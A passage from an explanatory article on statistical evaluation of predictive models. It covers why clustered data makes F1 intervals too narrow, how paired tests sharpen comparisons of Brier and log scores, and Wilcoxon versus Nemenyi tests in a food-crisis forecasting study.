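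The same problem affects an example in Takahashi and colleagues' paper. They report a macro F1 of 0.805, with an interval from 0.801 to 0.809, for a system that classifies sleep stages. The interval is probably much too narrow, because the 59,000 half-minute recordings used to calculate it come from only 62 people.

Small improvements in F1 can take a lot of grouped data to confirm. Another simulation in *Beyond Point Estimates* used a model with a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.85, which gave it an F1 of about 0.82. To have an 80% chance of showing that this F1 was above 0.80, the simulation required 71 groups of 100 cases.

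### Testing a difference in proper scores

Average proper scores are easier to compare than F1-scores, because a proper scoring rule gives each case its own score. We can subtract one forecaster's score from the other's on every case, average the differences and divide by the standard error of that average.

Take the earlier forecasts of crisis or no crisis, where one forecaster reports the 5% base rate every time and the other reports 20% for 200 cases and 1.25% for 800. If we treat the two average scores as if they came from separate samples, the difference in Brier score is well within the margin of error. Pairing the cases gives a different answer:

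| Score | Average improvement | Standard error, unpaired | Standard error, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.0035 |
| Log | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.010 |

The paired improvement is 3.2 standard errors on the Brier score and 4.5 on the log score. Pairing helps so much because most of the variation in both forecasters' scores comes from whether a crisis happened, which is the same for both.

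The differences must also be independent, or the test must account for any dependence between them. Economists often use the Diebold–Mariano test, which adjusts for correlation over time. *SHAPE* instead resampled its data in 30-day blocks to calculate its intervals. Another option is to average the scores within each test period and compare the periods.

Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, take the last approach. They forecast three months ahead whether a district would be in a food crisis, under two official classification systems called IPC/CH and FEWS NET. They compared two machine-learning models, TabPFN and HistXGBoost, with a persistence forecast that repeats the latest known classification. Both models did better than persistence on F1, though by less under FEWS NET. The table gives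 p-values for differences in the Brier score between test periods, first for all districts and then only for districts whose status changed at some point:

| Comparison | IPC/CH, all | IPC/CH, changing | FEWS NET, all | FEWS NET, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN and persistence | 0.002 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| HistXGBoost and persistence | 0.003 | <0.001 | 0.495 | 0.018 |
| TabPFN and HistXGBoost | 0.083 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

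The models therefore generally beat persistence on both F1 and the Brier score. The exception is HistXGBoost across all FEWS NET districts, where its advantage on the Brier score could easily be chance. This is a weak result for HistXGBoost, because persistence is at a disadvantage on the Brier score. Persistence gives only labels, which are scored as if they were certain forecasts.

The choice of significance test matters too. The p-values above come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the size of the differences. Machefer and colleagues also used the Nemenyi test, which uses only the models' ranks in each period and corrects for multiple comparisons. For TabPFN and HistXGBoost in the changing IPC/CH districts, the p-value was 0.004 on the Wilcoxon test and 0.539 on the Nemenyi test. The reported ranks imply only 16 test periods, so a test that doesn't use the size of each difference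 could easily miss a real one.
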